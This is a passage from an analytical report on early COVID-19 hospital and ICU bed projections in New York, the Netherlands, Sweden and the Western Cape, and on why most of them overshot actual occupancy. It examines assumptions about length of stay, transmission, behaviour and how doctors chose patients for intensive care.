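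However, this error is unlikely to be the main reason for New York's figures. Scaling Penn's base case from the 618,000 people its three hospitals served to New York's 19.5 million gives a peak of 141,000 hospital beds. With Hupert's hospital share of 2% instead of Penn's 2.5%, the peak is 113,000. The close match with the state's numbers is partly coincidence and is not evidence of how the consultants calculated them. But the calculation shows that an uncontrolled epidemic could have filled that many beds even with a realistic hospital share. With a share of 17%, it gives almost a million beds, far more than anyone projected.

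Most of the gap therefore came from the fall in transmission. Immunity can explain little of it, because with 20% of people immune, an R₀ of 2.7 would still give an effective reproduction number of about 2.2. The closures and voluntary caution began within days of each other, so their effects cannot be separated in New York's data. Cuomo credited New Yorkers for following the rules.

The projections of 1 April are harder to excuse. Cuomo said that 75,000 beds would be needed if compliance with distancing was high, and he expected the peak at the end of April, according to CNN's *New York Governor Cuomo Gives Update on Coronavirus Response* (2020). Nine days later the number of patients was levelling off at a quarter of that figure. Columbia's national projections from around this time were based on contacts falling by 20% or 30%, according to the Mailman School of Public Health's *Latest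 COVID-19 Projections Point to Spring Peak*. In a model with an R₀ of 2.7, a 30% cut still leaves each case infecting 1.9 others.

Even if crowded hospitals had turned away enough patients to make true demand 50% higher than recorded, the projection of 140,000 would still have been five times too high.

Hupert had given state officials a better estimate before mid-March. He expected a peak of 13,800 to 61,000 hospital patients, including those in intensive care. The actual peak of just under 19,000 was near the bottom of this range. The range was wide, but its upper end was less than half of 140,000. That upper end would also have justified a large expansion, since 61,000 COVID-19 patients would have overfilled every hospital in the state.

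### Field hospitals and cancelled surgery

Cuomo ordered every hospital to increase its capacity by at least 50% and asked them to try to double it. He also planned an overflow site with more than 1,000 beds in each New York City borough and in the surrounding counties, according to Rev (2020). The largest site, in Manhattan's Javits convention center, had roughly 2,500 beds and was treating 300 patients on 10 April. Nationwide, the field hospitals that the Army Corps of Engineers helped build cost at least $660 million, and most had treated no patients nearly four months into the pandemic.

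Expanding existing hospitals was more useful. At its peak on 7 April, Northwell had about 5,500 patients, 1,500 more than its usual beds could hold. It had cancelled non-urgent surgery on 16 March and discharged several thousand patients over the next week and a half. Only about 2,100 of its patients at the peak did not have COVID-19, so emptying beds helped at least as much as adding them. Northwell's main regret was that the 500 agency nurses it hired had not arrived a week earlier.

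The fall in other demand also harmed some patients. Hupert said that emergency visits for asthma in New York City almost stopped. At Doylestown Hospital near Philadelphia, the chief medical officer told WHYY that patients were arriving ten days after heart attacks, and too long after strokes to be treated. Fear of infection probably kept many of these people away, so a lower bed projection would not necessarily have brought them in sooner.

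### Discharges to nursing homes

The most serious accusation is that the projections led to the state's 25 March directive on discharging COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, which Chin and colleagues call a major mistake. They note that more than 5,800 people died in New York's nursing homes and argue that many of these deaths were avoidable. But that total includes residents who caught the virus from staff, visitors or each other, so it does not measure the directive's effect.

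New York's health department defended the policy in a July 2020 report. It argued that infected staff had brought the virus into nursing homes, and that deaths there peaked on 8 April, about a week before admissions from hospitals did. The department was judging its own decision, but the timing is evidence against the discharges as the main cause. The discharges could still have caused additional deaths, especially in homes that had no cases before.

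The effect of the projections is also uncertain. Some New York hospitals ran out of beds and had to transfer patients, so officials might have wanted to free beds even with an accurate statewide forecast. But the Javits Center had about 2,200 empty beds on 10 April. If the state could have staffed them for recovering patients, it would have had an alternative to nursing homes.

### Planning too high and planning too low

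An unused bed usually does less harm than a missing one, so planners should prepare for more patients than they expect. Under a standard rule from inventory theory, if being one bed short does nine times as much harm as having one bed unused, planners should prepare enough beds to leave a 10% chance of a shortage. The rule requires a probability for each level of demand. A worst case of 140,000 beds has no probability, so planners cannot use it to decide whether the last 50,000 beds are worth preparing.

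Applying the rule also requires counting the harms of overestimating. One is unnecessary spending. Cuomo wanted 30,000 ventilators, which he said cost at least $25,000 each, or at least $750 million in total. Overestimates can also delay treatment, possibly contribute to infections in nursing homes, and damage trust. The New York Times reported that conservative commentators were using the gap between the projections and the outcome to argue against distancing, although distancing was probably the main reason for the gap.

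The right margin depends on how long each measure takes and how easily managers can reverse it. A hospital needs only a few days' warning to convert a ward or adapt anaesthesia machines for intensive care, according to *A Predictive Model for Patient Census and Ventilator Requirements at Individual Hospitals*. Northwell completed its expansion within two weeks. Managers can base such steps on short-term forecasts that they update daily, as Penn did when deciding whether to accept transfers. Ordering ventilators or building a hospital takes longer, so New York had to base those decisions on projections made before anyone could measure the effect of its restrictions.

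## The Netherlands: when the assumed stay went from 10 to 23 days

On 29 March 2020 Jacco Wallinga, the chief modeller at the Dutch public health institute RIVM, said that the Netherlands would most likely have 2,500 COVID-19 patients in intensive care by mid-April. DutchNews.nl's *RIVM tempers intensive care expectations as corona cases continue to rise* (2020) attributes the new figure to patients staying 23 days on average, instead of the 10 that RIVM had assumed earlier, and to admissions rising faster than expected. The number of patients peaked in early April at a little over 1,400, according to DutchNews.nl's *More than 1500 intensive care beds needed for next three years* (2020). MPs wanted to know why RIVM had assumed such a short stay. The parliamentary record suggests that the change in the assumed stay contributed little to the jump to 2,500.

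### The forecasts of late March

The Netherlands had about 1,150 ICU beds for 17 million people, and planners at first set aside half of them for COVID-19. On 25 March, Diederik Gommers, who chaired the Dutch intensive care society, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care had risen from 96 to 487 in the week to 23 March (*Verslag van een technische briefing*, 2020), which means it had doubled every three days.

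The table lists RIVM's forecasts in order. The first comes from a planning sheet published by the health ministry (VWS, 2020), and the third from the ministry's *Informatie IC-capaciteit* (2020).

| Date | COVID-19 patients forecast in intensive care |
|---|---|
| 21 March | 1,100 to 1,200 on 2 April |
| 25 March | 1,100 on 1 April, rising to a peak of 1,700 in late May |
| 27 March | 1,100 around 1 April |
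| 29 March | 2,500 in mid-April |

By 29 March the units already held almost 1,000 patients, so the forecast for 1 April was coming true about two days early.

The new figure was alarming because it exceeded even the planned surge capacity. Gommers had asked every hospital to double its ICU beds, for a national total of 2,400, and expected patients without COVID-19 to need 500 of them. That left 1,900 for COVID-19 patients, 600 too few. He did not know how hospitals would provide intensive care beyond that capacity, though he suggested moving as many as 500 patients to Germany.

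### Where the two assumptions came from

Jaap van Dissel, who led RIVM's infectious disease centre, explained the 10 days at the next briefing, on 1 April. In the transcript, a second *Verslag van een technische briefing* (2020) from the Tweede Kamer, he says that RIVM began modelling before the country had any patients, so it took its first values from an international network of modelling groups that worked with the World Health Organization. Imperial College London belonged to this network, and VWS's *Factsheet Modellen*, an undated note from the health ministry, says that the 10 days matched the stay in Imperial's model. Dutch planners therefore began with the same borrowed figure as the Australians.

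The 23-day figure came from data on Dutch patients. Van Dissel said that RIVM had switched to Dutch data on 19 or 20 March, as soon as it had enough. But the first Dutch patient had come forward only around 27 February, three weeks earlier, so hardly anyone could have completed a 23-day stay by then. RIVM must have estimated how much longer the patients still in intensive care would stay. Even on 1 April, Gommers counted only about 175 deaths and 40 patients who had left intensive care alive, out of 1,400 admissions, so about 85% of the stays were unfinished.

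According to the factsheet, RIVM also adjusted its model because Dutch hospitals admitted fewer people over 80 to intensive care. That change lowered the number of beds needed, while the longer stay raised it.

Van Dissel's dates conflict with the impression that Wallinga's interview left. The charts MPs saw on 25 March already assumed a stay of about three weeks, and the transcript of that day confirms it. Van Dissel called the weekend's communication very unfortunate because it presented a change from more than a week earlier as new. The ministry's papers fit his account. RIVM's forecast for the start of April hardly moved between 21 and 27 March, as one would expect if the model had already changed.

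### How much the longer stay explains

One MP told van Dissel that going from 10 days to 23 was a 230% increase with an enormous impact. The increase is 130%, and the growth-adjusted occupancy formula gives a much smaller effect on beds for late March, when admissions were still rising. The number of ICU patients doubled in about six days between 23 and 29 March, and RIVM's slides for the 1 April briefing (van Dissel, 2020, *Technische briefing Tweede Kamer*) give a doubling time of four to seven days for the modelled epidemic. The table assumes exponentially distributed stays.

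| Admissions | Beds per daily admission, 10-day stay | Beds per daily admission, 23-day stay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every 4 days | 3.7 | 4.6 | 26% |
| Double every 6 days | 4.6 | 6.3 | 36% |
| Double every 7 days | 5.0 | 7.0 | 40% |
| Double every 6 days, then level for two weeks | 8.7 | 13.9 | 60% |
| Level throughout | 10 | 23 | 130% |

The fourth row is the most favourable realistic case for the longer stay, because admissions stop growing on 1 April and the bed figure is for two weeks later.

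The size of the revision is less certain, because the record contains no earlier forecast for mid-April. RIVM's 25 March forecast rose from 1,100 on 1 April to 1,700 in late May, so a smooth curve would have reached about 1,400 by mid-April. Compared with that estimate, the new figure was almost 80% higher.

If RIVM did raise its assumed stay from 10 to 23 days between the two forecasts, that change alone would have raised the forecast from 1,400 to about 1,900 with admissions still growing, or to 2,240 in the favourable case. Admissions would then have had to be 12% to 31% higher to reach 2,500. But if the earlier forecast already assumed 21 days, the change to 23 would have added only 3% or 4%, so nearly all of the revision must have come from expecting over 70% more admissions.

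Van Dissel's explanation on 1 April supports this. He said that fitting the model to the actual ICU numbers gave a higher reproduction number than before, which made the peak earlier and higher. A week earlier, he had shown that raising the initial reproduction number from 2 to 2.4 changed the curves greatly, but he had expected the Netherlands to be near the lower end of that range.

He also showed that when stays varied between patients instead of all lasting 23 days, the peak was about the same height but the decline took longer. Individual stays probably varied in the earlier model too. Code released by VWS, apparently from an early version of RIVM's model, uses stays with a mean of 10 days and a wide spread.

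### Why 2,500 patients never came

The forecast rise from almost 1,000 patients on 29 March to 2,500 on 15 April meant a net increase of about 88 a day for 17 days. Gommers reported that the net increase had been just under 100 a day between 25 and 28 March, but might already be slowing towards 60. For the forecast to be right, growth had to stay close to its fastest late-March rate until mid-April.

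With a mean stay of 23 days, the forecast also implied about 165 admissions a day, far more than hospitals received. By 7 April, Dutch ICUs had admitted 1,993 COVID-19 patients, according to *Technische briefing* (Gommers, 2020), and the total had risen by roughly 90 a day since the start of the month. At that pace it would have reached about 2,700 by 15 April, so the units could have held 2,500 patients only if almost nobody had died or recovered.

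The 23-day assumption may also have been too long. Later Dutch data put the mean stay at 15 days for patients aged 60 to 69. If all patients in March had averaged 15 days, assuming 23 would have made the forecast 15% to 24% too high, depending on whether admissions were still growing. That is much less than the actual error of almost 80%. Stays shortened towards the end of the first wave, so 23 days may have been closer to the true average for March patients.

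On 1 April there was already some evidence that the surge would peak early. Van Dissel estimated from hospital admissions that the effective reproduction number had fallen below 1, perhaps to 0.3, although he stressed the uncertainty. If transmission had fallen that far in the second half of March, admissions would have had to start falling in early April. An MP read the ICU chart from the same presentation as showing a peak about a month away, but the peak came within days.

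The forecast of 25 March had been more accurate about the size of the peak. Its figure of 1,700 was only about 20% too high, but it put the peak some seven weeks too late. For a manager deciding how fast to expand, the timing error was more dangerous than the error in size. Gommers had welcomed the late date because it would give hospitals time to take delivery of ventilators.

### RIVM's transmission model

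*Projecting COVID-19 intensive care admissions for policy advice, the Netherlands*, by RIVM's modellers Klinkenberg, Backer and colleagues (2024), describes and tests the model they used from 28 March 2020 to 6 January 2021. They updated it every week for the government's medical advisers. The national centre that distributed patients among hospitals also made weekly forecasts, by extending the current growth in admissions. That method could not predict the effect of measures the government had just changed, which RIVM's model had to do.

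The model divides the population into nine age groups, from 0–9 to 80 and over. Within each group, people move through the SEEIIR compartments: susceptible, two exposed stages, two infectious stages, and recovered or dead. They leave each of the exposed and infectious stages at the same rate. Using two stages of each kind helps the model match the observed time between one infection and the next, much as the three incubation stages in EpiBeds help that model match observed timing.

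For a susceptible person in age group i, the daily rate of infection is

λᵢ(t) = β(t) × sᵢ × Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(t) hⱼ Iⱼ(t) / N

Iⱼ is the number of infectious people in group j, and N is the total population. The contact rate between groups i and j is cᵢⱼ, while sᵢ and hⱼ account for age differences in how easily people catch the virus and pass it on. The factor β covers everything else that affects transmission.

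The contact rates form a nine-by-nine table called a contact matrix. Klinkenberg and colleagues started from a Dutch survey of 2016–17 in which people wrote down everyone they met in a day, and where. Whenever the government changed its measures, two researchers independently estimated how much each age group's contacts would rise or fall at school, at work, during leisure and so on. They agreed on a range for each number and drew 200 possible matrices from those ranges. At the end of May they revised all their estimates to match a contact survey from early April.

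This procedure relies on judgement, which the modellers then corrected by fitting β to the daily number of ICU admissions, allowing for admissions that hospitals had not yet reported. They kept β constant for long periods and let it jump only on dates when the measures changed, except in March 2020, when they estimated two dates from the data. They used a statistical criterion to choose the jumps that improved the fit enough to justify an extra parameter. β would not have needed to change if the two researchers had judged the contacts correctly, so each jump measures the error in their estimates.

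A second part of the model estimates how many infections lead to hospital and ICU admissions, by age. About 24% of Dutch hospital patients in their sixties went on to intensive care, close to Report 9's 27%. Among those aged 80 and over, the share was 3.5%, far below Report 9's 71%, although the Dutch figure counts only patients whom doctors admitted to intensive care.

For each projection, the modellers ran 200 simulations over three weeks. They held β at its latest value, with random variation of up to 2% either way, and used the full set of 200 matrices for the most recent period because ICU data did not yet reflect how people had responded. Patients in their sixties entered intensive care about 13 days after infection, on average. Most admissions in the first half of a projection therefore came from people who were already infected, and only the later part depended heavily on future contacts.

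### How accurate the three-week projections were

Most of the admissions hospitals later recorded fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. Klinkenberg and colleagues say the projections matched the admissions "remarkably well", but in their main text they don't report the coverage percentage, which would allow a comparison with other models. They identify three periods in which the model missed.

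| Period | Projections | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2020 | Too high | People cut their contacts more than the measures required |
| August 2020 | Sometimes too high | None beyond the low number of admissions |
| November 2020 | Sometimes too low | Winter conditions, and perhaps weaker compliance |

The fitted model showed an extreme drop in transmission for about a week after the March lockdown began, then a return to roughly the level the researchers had expected. They think people were reacting to the rapid rise in hospital patients. A separate Dutch analysis found a similar brief drop. The drop also helps explain why the forecast of 2,500 was too high, since the ICU patients of early and mid-April would have been infected in late March.

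In mid-November β had to rise well above the expected level. The paper's summary attributes this to the season, while its discussion also mentions that people may have followed the rules less closely. After the modellers added a seasonal effect in January 2021, they needed a much smaller correction. That supports the seasonal explanation but does not prove it, because the seasonal effect could also have captured a fall in compliance at the same time.

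The projections improved within weeks of each miss, once the change showed up in new admissions. Klinkenberg and colleagues attribute the misses to wrong expectations about contacts, not to intervals that were too narrow. The two explanations are hard to separate, because contacts were the main unknown and an interval that leaves out plausible changes in them is too narrow.

The test covers new ICU admissions, not occupied beds. An error in the assumed length of stay cannot affect the number of admissions, so the good results don't show how well RIVM would have forecast occupied beds or whether 23 days was a reasonable assumption.

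Hospital records eventually gave RIVM a stable figure. After the first wave, patients aged 60 to 69 spent a mean of 15 days in intensive care, and 10% stayed longer than 34 days. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 days, 10% of stays exceed 34.5 days, so the simple formula used above describes the long stays in this age group well. Patients in this group who left intensive care spent an average of 10 more days on a ward.

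### A forecast for a single hospital

By 25 March, Dutch doctors had moved so many people out of the southern province of North Brabant that more of its ICU patients were outside the province than in it. A national projection could not show whether a particular hospital had room for another patient. Baas and colleagues at the University of Twente built a model that forecasts ward and ICU occupancy at a single hospital up to five days ahead, using only that hospital's records.

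It first fits a Richards curve to the running total of admissions:

Λ(t) = L + (R − L) / [1 + δe^(−k(t−t₀))]^(1/δ)

The total rises from L to R. The speed of the rise depends on k and its timing on t₀, while δ makes the curve asymmetric. When δ is 1, the curve is logistic. If a hospital has too little data to estimate all five numbers, the program sets L to zero and then, if necessary, δ to 1.

The second part treats the ward and the ICU as two linked queues with unlimited beds. The program simulates new arrivals from the curve and gives each patient one of four routes: ward only, ICU only, ward then ICU, or ICU then ward. It draws lengths of stay from the hospital's past patients, using a method that accounts for those not yet discharged. For a patient who has already spent 12 days in the ICU, it draws only from stays longer than 12 days. After 1,000 simulations, it reports the average number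 of beds filled, the likely maximum and a 95% interval for each.

Baas and colleagues tested the model on four hospitals in the first wave, using only the data available on each day. They compared it with a simple rule that uses the past week's average occupancy as the forecast. The table gives the results for forecasts three days ahead, with errors in beds.

| Hospital | Average ICU error, model | Average ICU error, simple rule | ICU coverage | Ward coverage |
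|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden University Medical Centre | 0.7 | 1.0 | 90% | 67% |
| HagaZiekenhuis, The Hague | 1.0 | 1.3 | 94% | 66% |
| Rijnstate, Arnhem | 1.0 | 1.1 | 99% | 70% |
| Elisabeth-TweeSteden, Tilburg | 1.7 | 2.3 | 94% | 78% |

A forecast that is off by one or two ICU beds is accurate enough to help a manager decide whether to accept a transfer. In forecasts five days ahead, the errors grew to between 0.9 and 2.4 beds, still slightly smaller than those from the simple rule of averaging the past week's counts. That rule is easy to beat because the average always lags behind a rising or falling count, and using the latest count as the forecast would have been a harder test.

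The ward forecasts were less reliable. Their intervals were too narrow, probably because the model ignores uncertainty about the fitted curve and the estimated stays. The problem was worst for forecasts of the maximum over the next three days, which are, according to the paper, the most valuable to hospitals and very close to the outcome. Their average errors were modest, at one to four ward beds, but the 95% intervals contained the actual ward maximum only 19% to 40% of the time, compared with 78% to 84% for the ICU. A manager who relied on the upper limit of the ward interval would have run short of beds far more often than expected.

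The test also missed some of the hardest conditions, because it began between 23 March and 15 April and ran until 10 July, mostly during the decline. When it started, only five patients had left the ICU at HagaZiekenhuis and seven at Rijnstate, so there was very little evidence about length of stay. The researchers also left out patients transferred from other hospitals, because the curve predicts only a hospital's own arrivals, although transfers were a large part of what Dutch ICUs had to plan for in March 2020. All four hospitals nevertheless adopted the forecasts in the second wave, and doctors in Leiden checked them daily.

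## Sweden and the Western Cape: projections far above the beds used

Sweden relied much more than the Netherlands on people voluntarily reducing their contacts. It kept restaurants, shops and most schools open in spring 2020. Two academic models projected that without a lockdown it would need 30 to 40 times as many ICU beds as it had. In the Western Cape, the South African province around Cape Town, a national model projected at least 2,000 ICU patients by mid-July, but the actual peak was 320. Most of the error in both places came from overestimating the epidemic, but some came from how doctors chose patients for intensive care.

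### Two models of the Swedish epidemic

Gardner and colleagues posted the more pessimistic model in mid-April 2020. It simulated each of Sweden's 10.09 million residents individually and was similar to the model behind Imperial College's Report 9. The researchers estimated infections in each county from ICU admissions in the second half of March, assuming that 2.95% of infected people would go to hospital and 30% of those would need intensive care. They then set transmission so that the epidemic doubled every three days, as European data suggested, or every five days, which matched the growth in Swedish deaths.

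The team represented Swedish policy by changing the contacts of particular groups. In the model, students aged 15 to 22 stayed away from school, people over 70 cut their contacts at work and in the community by 75%, and 90% of people with symptoms stayed at home after the first day. Healthy people under 70 otherwise lived as before. Under these assumptions, half of the susceptible population would catch the virus by 20 or 27 April, depending on the doubling time. ICU demand would peak in the first half of May at 20,000 patients or more, over 40 times the number of beds.

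The second model, a compartmental one described in *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* (Sjödin, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), added hospital and ICU compartments to the SEIR equations. It divided each municipality's population into three age groups and allowed people to carry the virus between municipalities. The team revised the paper several times between April and September, and its best-known numbers come from different scenarios.

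The table compares each scenario's peak with the 526 ICU beds Sweden had before the pandemic. The first version's peak, the Public Health Agency's planning figure and the observed number come from the commentator Johan Norberg (in *Can we trust Covid modelling?*).

| Projection | Scenario | Peak ICU patients | Multiple of 526 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, April | Official policy, no other change in behaviour | Over 20,000 | About 40 |
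| Sjödin and colleagues, 7 April | No lockdown (highest curve) | Over 16,000 | 30 |
| Sjödin and colleagues, 10 May | No measures | Almost 10,000 | 19 |
| Sjödin and colleagues, 10 May | Moderate distancing, shielding of older people, better isolation of the sick | Below 500 | Just under 1 |
| Sjödin and colleagues, September | (a) No measures | Over 10,000 | About 20 |
| | (b) Modest distancing under 60, moderate from 60 | About 9,000 | 17 |
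| | (c) Modest distancing under 60, moderately strong from 60 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| | (d) Moderate distancing under 60, strong or very strong from 60, better isolation of the sick | Just above 500 | 1 |
| | (e) Moderate distancing under 60, strong from 60, even better isolation | Below 300 | 0.6 |
| Public Health Agency | Worst case for planning | About 1,700 | 3 |
| Observed from mid-April | | 500 to 550 | 1 |

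The fall from 16,000 to about 10,000 was a revision, because both figures describe an epidemic without strong measures. The team had started with Report 9's severity figures and later lowered them to fit Swedish data, which probably explains most of the change. The fall from 10,000 to 500 came from a change of scenario, so the thirtyfold difference between the first and last headline figures overstates the revision.

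Scenario (c) requires 14 times as many beds as scenario (d), although the distancing in (d) is only somewhat stronger. In (c) the epidemic keeps growing, and 9.3 million people have caught the virus by September, compared with 2.5 million in (d). Demand in (d) falls from April onwards while three-quarters of the population is still susceptible, so the effective reproduction number must be below 1. When that number is close to 1, a modest error in the assumptions about behaviour can change the projected number of beds tenfold.

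### What the Swedish case can test

A lockdown could not explain the low ICU use, because the main projection by Gardner's team assumed the policy Sweden already had. The team presented the result as a prediction and wrote that its value would become much clearer over the following two weeks. ICU numbers stopped rising at about that time.

The team's projection for strict measures was also too high. The model projected ICU demand of at least ten times capacity even if Sweden had closed all schools and non-essential businesses on 10 April and told everyone to keep their distance. Sweden did much less than this and needed about one-fortieth of the beds projected for its existing policy. Later tightening of the rules therefore cannot explain the gap.

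Norberg goes too far in calling Sweden a "perfect experiment" for the claim that only lockdowns made the models wrong. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 50 people, and *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland* (the Nordic comparison) describes the stricter rules it added later. More importantly, people changed their behaviour even when the policy stayed the same. The Swedish outcome refutes the assumption that people would do little more than the authorities asked. It does not show how many beds Sweden would have needed if people had lived normally, which is what scenario (a) and Report 9's scenario without measures describe.

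Norberg also says that patients never exceeded ICU capacity. That is true of the expanded capacity, which was about twice the original and still had roughly 30% to spare. But 550 COVID-19 patients alone would have exceeded the original 526 beds.

### Behaviour, severity and selective admission

Kamerlin and Kasson (2020), who had both worked on Gardner's model, tested the first explanation in *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures*. They added voluntary isolation to the model, and the versions in which a large part of the population isolated came closest to the number of deaths in Sweden. Barney (2020), in *Lack of COVID-19 Lockdown Increased Deaths in Sweden, Analysis Concludes*, reports that voluntary isolation cut the projected peak in ICU demand from 40 times the original capacity to five times.

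This is indirect evidence, because the researchers inferred the isolation from the death count instead of measuring it. Any other cause of slower transmission would have had the same effect in their model. Survey data do show that Swedes responded to advice. Among about 96,000 people who reported their habits, visits to crowded places dropped sharply at age 70, the age at which the official recommendation to isolate began. Gardner's model already included that response, but it didn't include caution among younger people.

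*COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden* (Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér, 2022) covers a later period, from autumn 2020 to spring 2021, when Swedish rules changed little. Standard models again projected far too much spread unless they included a continuous fall in contacts, which Google's location data did not show. People may have become more careful in ways that phones cannot record, but the models' assumption that everyone was equally susceptible or equally sociable may also have been wrong.

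Assumed severity explains much less of the error. Gardner's assumptions imply 8.9 ICU patients per 1,000 infections, about twice the English figure for the first wave. Halving the projected peak to correct for this would still leave it at 20 times capacity. In the final version of Sjödin's model, the scenario without measures uses 347,315 ICU bed-days for 10.1 million infections. That is 34 bed-days per 1,000 infections, about a quarter of Report 9's 132, yet demand still reached about 20 times the original capacity.

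The third explanation is that Swedish doctors sent fewer patients to intensive care than the models assumed. Gardner's team used international admission criteria, although the Stockholm region had issued new guidelines for COVID-19 patients on 17 March. Kamerlin and Kasson found that older patients with confirmed COVID-19 were more likely to die than to enter intensive care. They concluded that doctors probably considered each patient's chances of recovery, and that this reduced the load on ICUs but led to more deaths of high-risk patients outside them.

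The condition of the admitted patients fits this account. In a Swedish study reported by Medical Xpress (2021), ICU patients arrived with much lower blood oxygen than patients in other countries' studies. Three-quarters had severe respiratory failure, yet only 23% died in intensive care. Reserving beds for very ill people with a good chance of survival would explain both findings, although good treatment could also explain the low death rate.

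Selective admission cannot explain most of the fortyfold error, because it would not have lowered deaths. According to Norberg, Gardner's model projected 82,000 deaths by 1 July under Swedish policy. (The preprint's summary gives 96,000, but elsewhere the paper gives that figure for a scenario without any measures.) Sweden had about 4,700 deaths by early June, or 461 per million people. Even if three more weeks and some unrecorded deaths brought the true total to 8,000, the projection was ten times too high. If doctors had turned away most of 20,000 patients who needed intensive care, deaths would have been far closer to the projection.

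A slower epidemic also has a flatter peak, which explains some of the remaining difference between the errors in beds and deaths. From scenario (a) to scenario (d) of Sjödin's model, total ICU bed-days fall by a factor of eight and the peak by a factor of 20.

Selective admission could therefore explain at most the fivefold excess in Kamerlin and Kasson's model, and probably explains less. If they kept the earlier assumption that 30% of hospital patients need intensive care, that assumption alone would account for about half of the excess, since the share in England was 12.5%. Doctors in England and the Netherlands also rarely admitted very old patients to intensive care, so Sweden was less unusual than a comparison with Report 9's severity figures suggests.

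Sweden's ICU occupancy was low, but its death rate was much higher than its neighbours'. By 8 June Sweden had 461 deaths per million people, against 102 in Denmark, 58 in Finland and 44 in Norway. Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues, officials who ran the Swedish response, argue in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden* (2023) that recommendations worked about as well as legal restrictions did in comparable countries. ICU numbers cannot show whether they are right, because many of the Swedes who died never entered intensive care.

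### How reviewers scored the Swedish forecasts

In *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022) searched 1,672 articles and reports and found 12 studies that passed their check for bias. They added four Public Health Agency reports that had failed the check but had influenced policy. For ICU beds, they compared each model's projections with occupancy in the Stockholm region over the whole period the model covered.

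| Model | Timing | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sjödin and colleagues, published paper | Data to the end of May | 14% |
| Sjödin and colleagues, preprint | Data up to and including the peak | 22% |
| Public Health Agency, March | Before the peak | 224% |
| Public Health Agency, 3 April | Before the peak | 346% |
| Public Health Agency, 13 May | After the peak | 277% |
| Gardner and colleagues | Data from before the peak | 868% |
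| Kamerlin and Kasson | Data from before the peak | 931% |

No model that used only data from before the peak came close to the number of beds used. The 14% is for scenario (d), which Sjödin's team fitted to data running past the peak, so it mostly measures fit to past data. The team wrote that scenario (d) was not a forecast, but Gerlee and colleagues point out that the same paper used the words "predict" or "prediction" 16 times.

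According to the review's summary, only four studies had an average error below 20%. Its tables list only two such studies, the published Sjödin paper and a forecast of deaths with an error of 18%. Two more had errors of 22% and 23%. Since the reviewers classed errors of up to 30% as acceptable, the 20% threshold in the summary is probably wrong. Two of the four are versions of the same study.

The choice of scenario also affected the scores. Kamerlin and Kasson's paper includes a scenario with voluntary isolation, which cut the projected peak by a factor of eight, yet its score is slightly worse than that of Gardner's model. The reviewers describe the two curves as very similar, so they probably scored the projection that assumed only official policy. They also scaled national projections down to Stockholm by its share of the population. Stockholm was the centre of the Swedish epidemic and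 needed more beds than its population share, so this made the national overestimates look smaller than they were.

The Public Health Agency's planning figure of 1,700 was about three times too high, but it was a worst case. Sweden roughly doubled its ICU beds to about 1,050, which was enough. The figure of 20,000 would have been useless to a planner who believed it, because no hospital system can expand its ICU capacity fortyfold in a month.

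### The Western Cape projection

South Africa's health department asked a group of universities and public institutes, the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium, for projections. The group's *Estimating cases for COVID-19 in South Africa* (2020) describes the SEIR model behind its provincial figures of 6 May. The model assumed that 75% of infected people would have no symptoms and that 1.16% to 1.45% of the others would become critically ill. Together, these shares imply 2.9 to 3.6 ICU patients per 1,000 infections, fewer than in England. The model also assumed that ICU patients who recovered stayed 18 days and those who died stayed five.

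The consortium assumed that distancing would reduce transmission by only 10% to 20% once the strictest restrictions ended, and that people would not become more careful as deaths rose. It did not cap projected demand at the number of beds available, and said that demand would probably exceed capacity.

For the Western Cape, the model projected 2,000 ICU patients by mid-July in the best case and 5,300 at the peak in the worst, according to BusinessLIVE's *Why the models got the Western Cape so wrong*. The actual peak was 320. The projections were about 6 to 17 times that number, not the 12 to 16.5 times given in the article. The model also projected a peak between mid-July and mid-August, but hospital admissions peaked on 22 June.

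Local data improved the next projection. In June the South African COVID-19 Modelling Consortium fitted the model to each province's admissions and deaths up to 5 June. The consortium projected 780 ICU patients in the Western Cape in July, 2.4 times the actual peak. It also warned that demand would probably exceed the province's expanded ICU capacity during June.

The provincial government struggled to follow these changes. It first planned for 6,200 beds of all kinds, then raised the figure to 7,800 in late May (Winde, 2020, *Premier Alan Winde on Western Cape scenarios for Coronavirus Covid-19 peak*). In early July it lowered the figure, and the premier said that the peak would be "flatter, later and longer" (Polity, 2020). Admissions had already peaked more than a week earlier. COVID-19 patients never filled more than 1,900 hospital beds.

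### Why the Western Cape used so few ICU beds

A shortage of beds can explain only part of the low number. The province had 150 public ICU beds, planned to add 100 and to buy the use of 300 private ones, and counted another 300 in private hospitals, for a potential total of 850 (Engineering News' *Western Cape premier confirms increased pressure on hospital system*). Occupancy peaked at well under half of that. But some of the 850 beds may have lacked staff, and the consortium later named staff shortages as the main limit on South African hospitals. Some public units could also have been full while private beds were empty.

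Oxygen treatment outside intensive care also reduced the need for ICU beds. The early projections assumed that critically ill patients would need an ICU bed. Doctors then found that many could manage with high-flow nasal oxygen instead of a ventilator, often while lying on their stomachs. A provincial spokesman told the Daily Maverick that hospitals could provide this treatment in an ordinary acute bed.

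Cape Town planned for such patients. According to *A COVID-19 field hospital in a conference centre*, the most urgent need was for beds with oxygen but no ventilators, and the city's convention centre became a temporary hospital with 850 intermediate care beds. The Western Cape Government said in July that its intermediate beds had eased pressure on the acute hospitals.

However, moving patients from ICUs to wards does not reduce the total number in hospital, and that total was also far below the projections. The June model projected 4,380 to 6,820 patients in ordinary beds by 13 July. Even if all 1,900 patients in hospital at the actual peak had been in ordinary beds, the projection would have been 2.3 to 3.6 times the actual number, about the same error as for intensive care. So once the consortium used local hospital data, its main error was overestimating how many seriously ill people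 would reach hospital, not misjudging how hospitals would divide them between wards and ICUs.

Silal, Pulliam and colleagues (2023), in *The National COVID-19 Epi Model (NCEM)*, examined four possible reasons for the early plateau:

- Some people were immune from the start, perhaps because of earlier infections with other coronaviruses.
- People became more careful when local deaths rose.
- People kept following precautions after the rules relaxed.
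- People with many contacts caught the virus first, and transmission slowed once they were immune.

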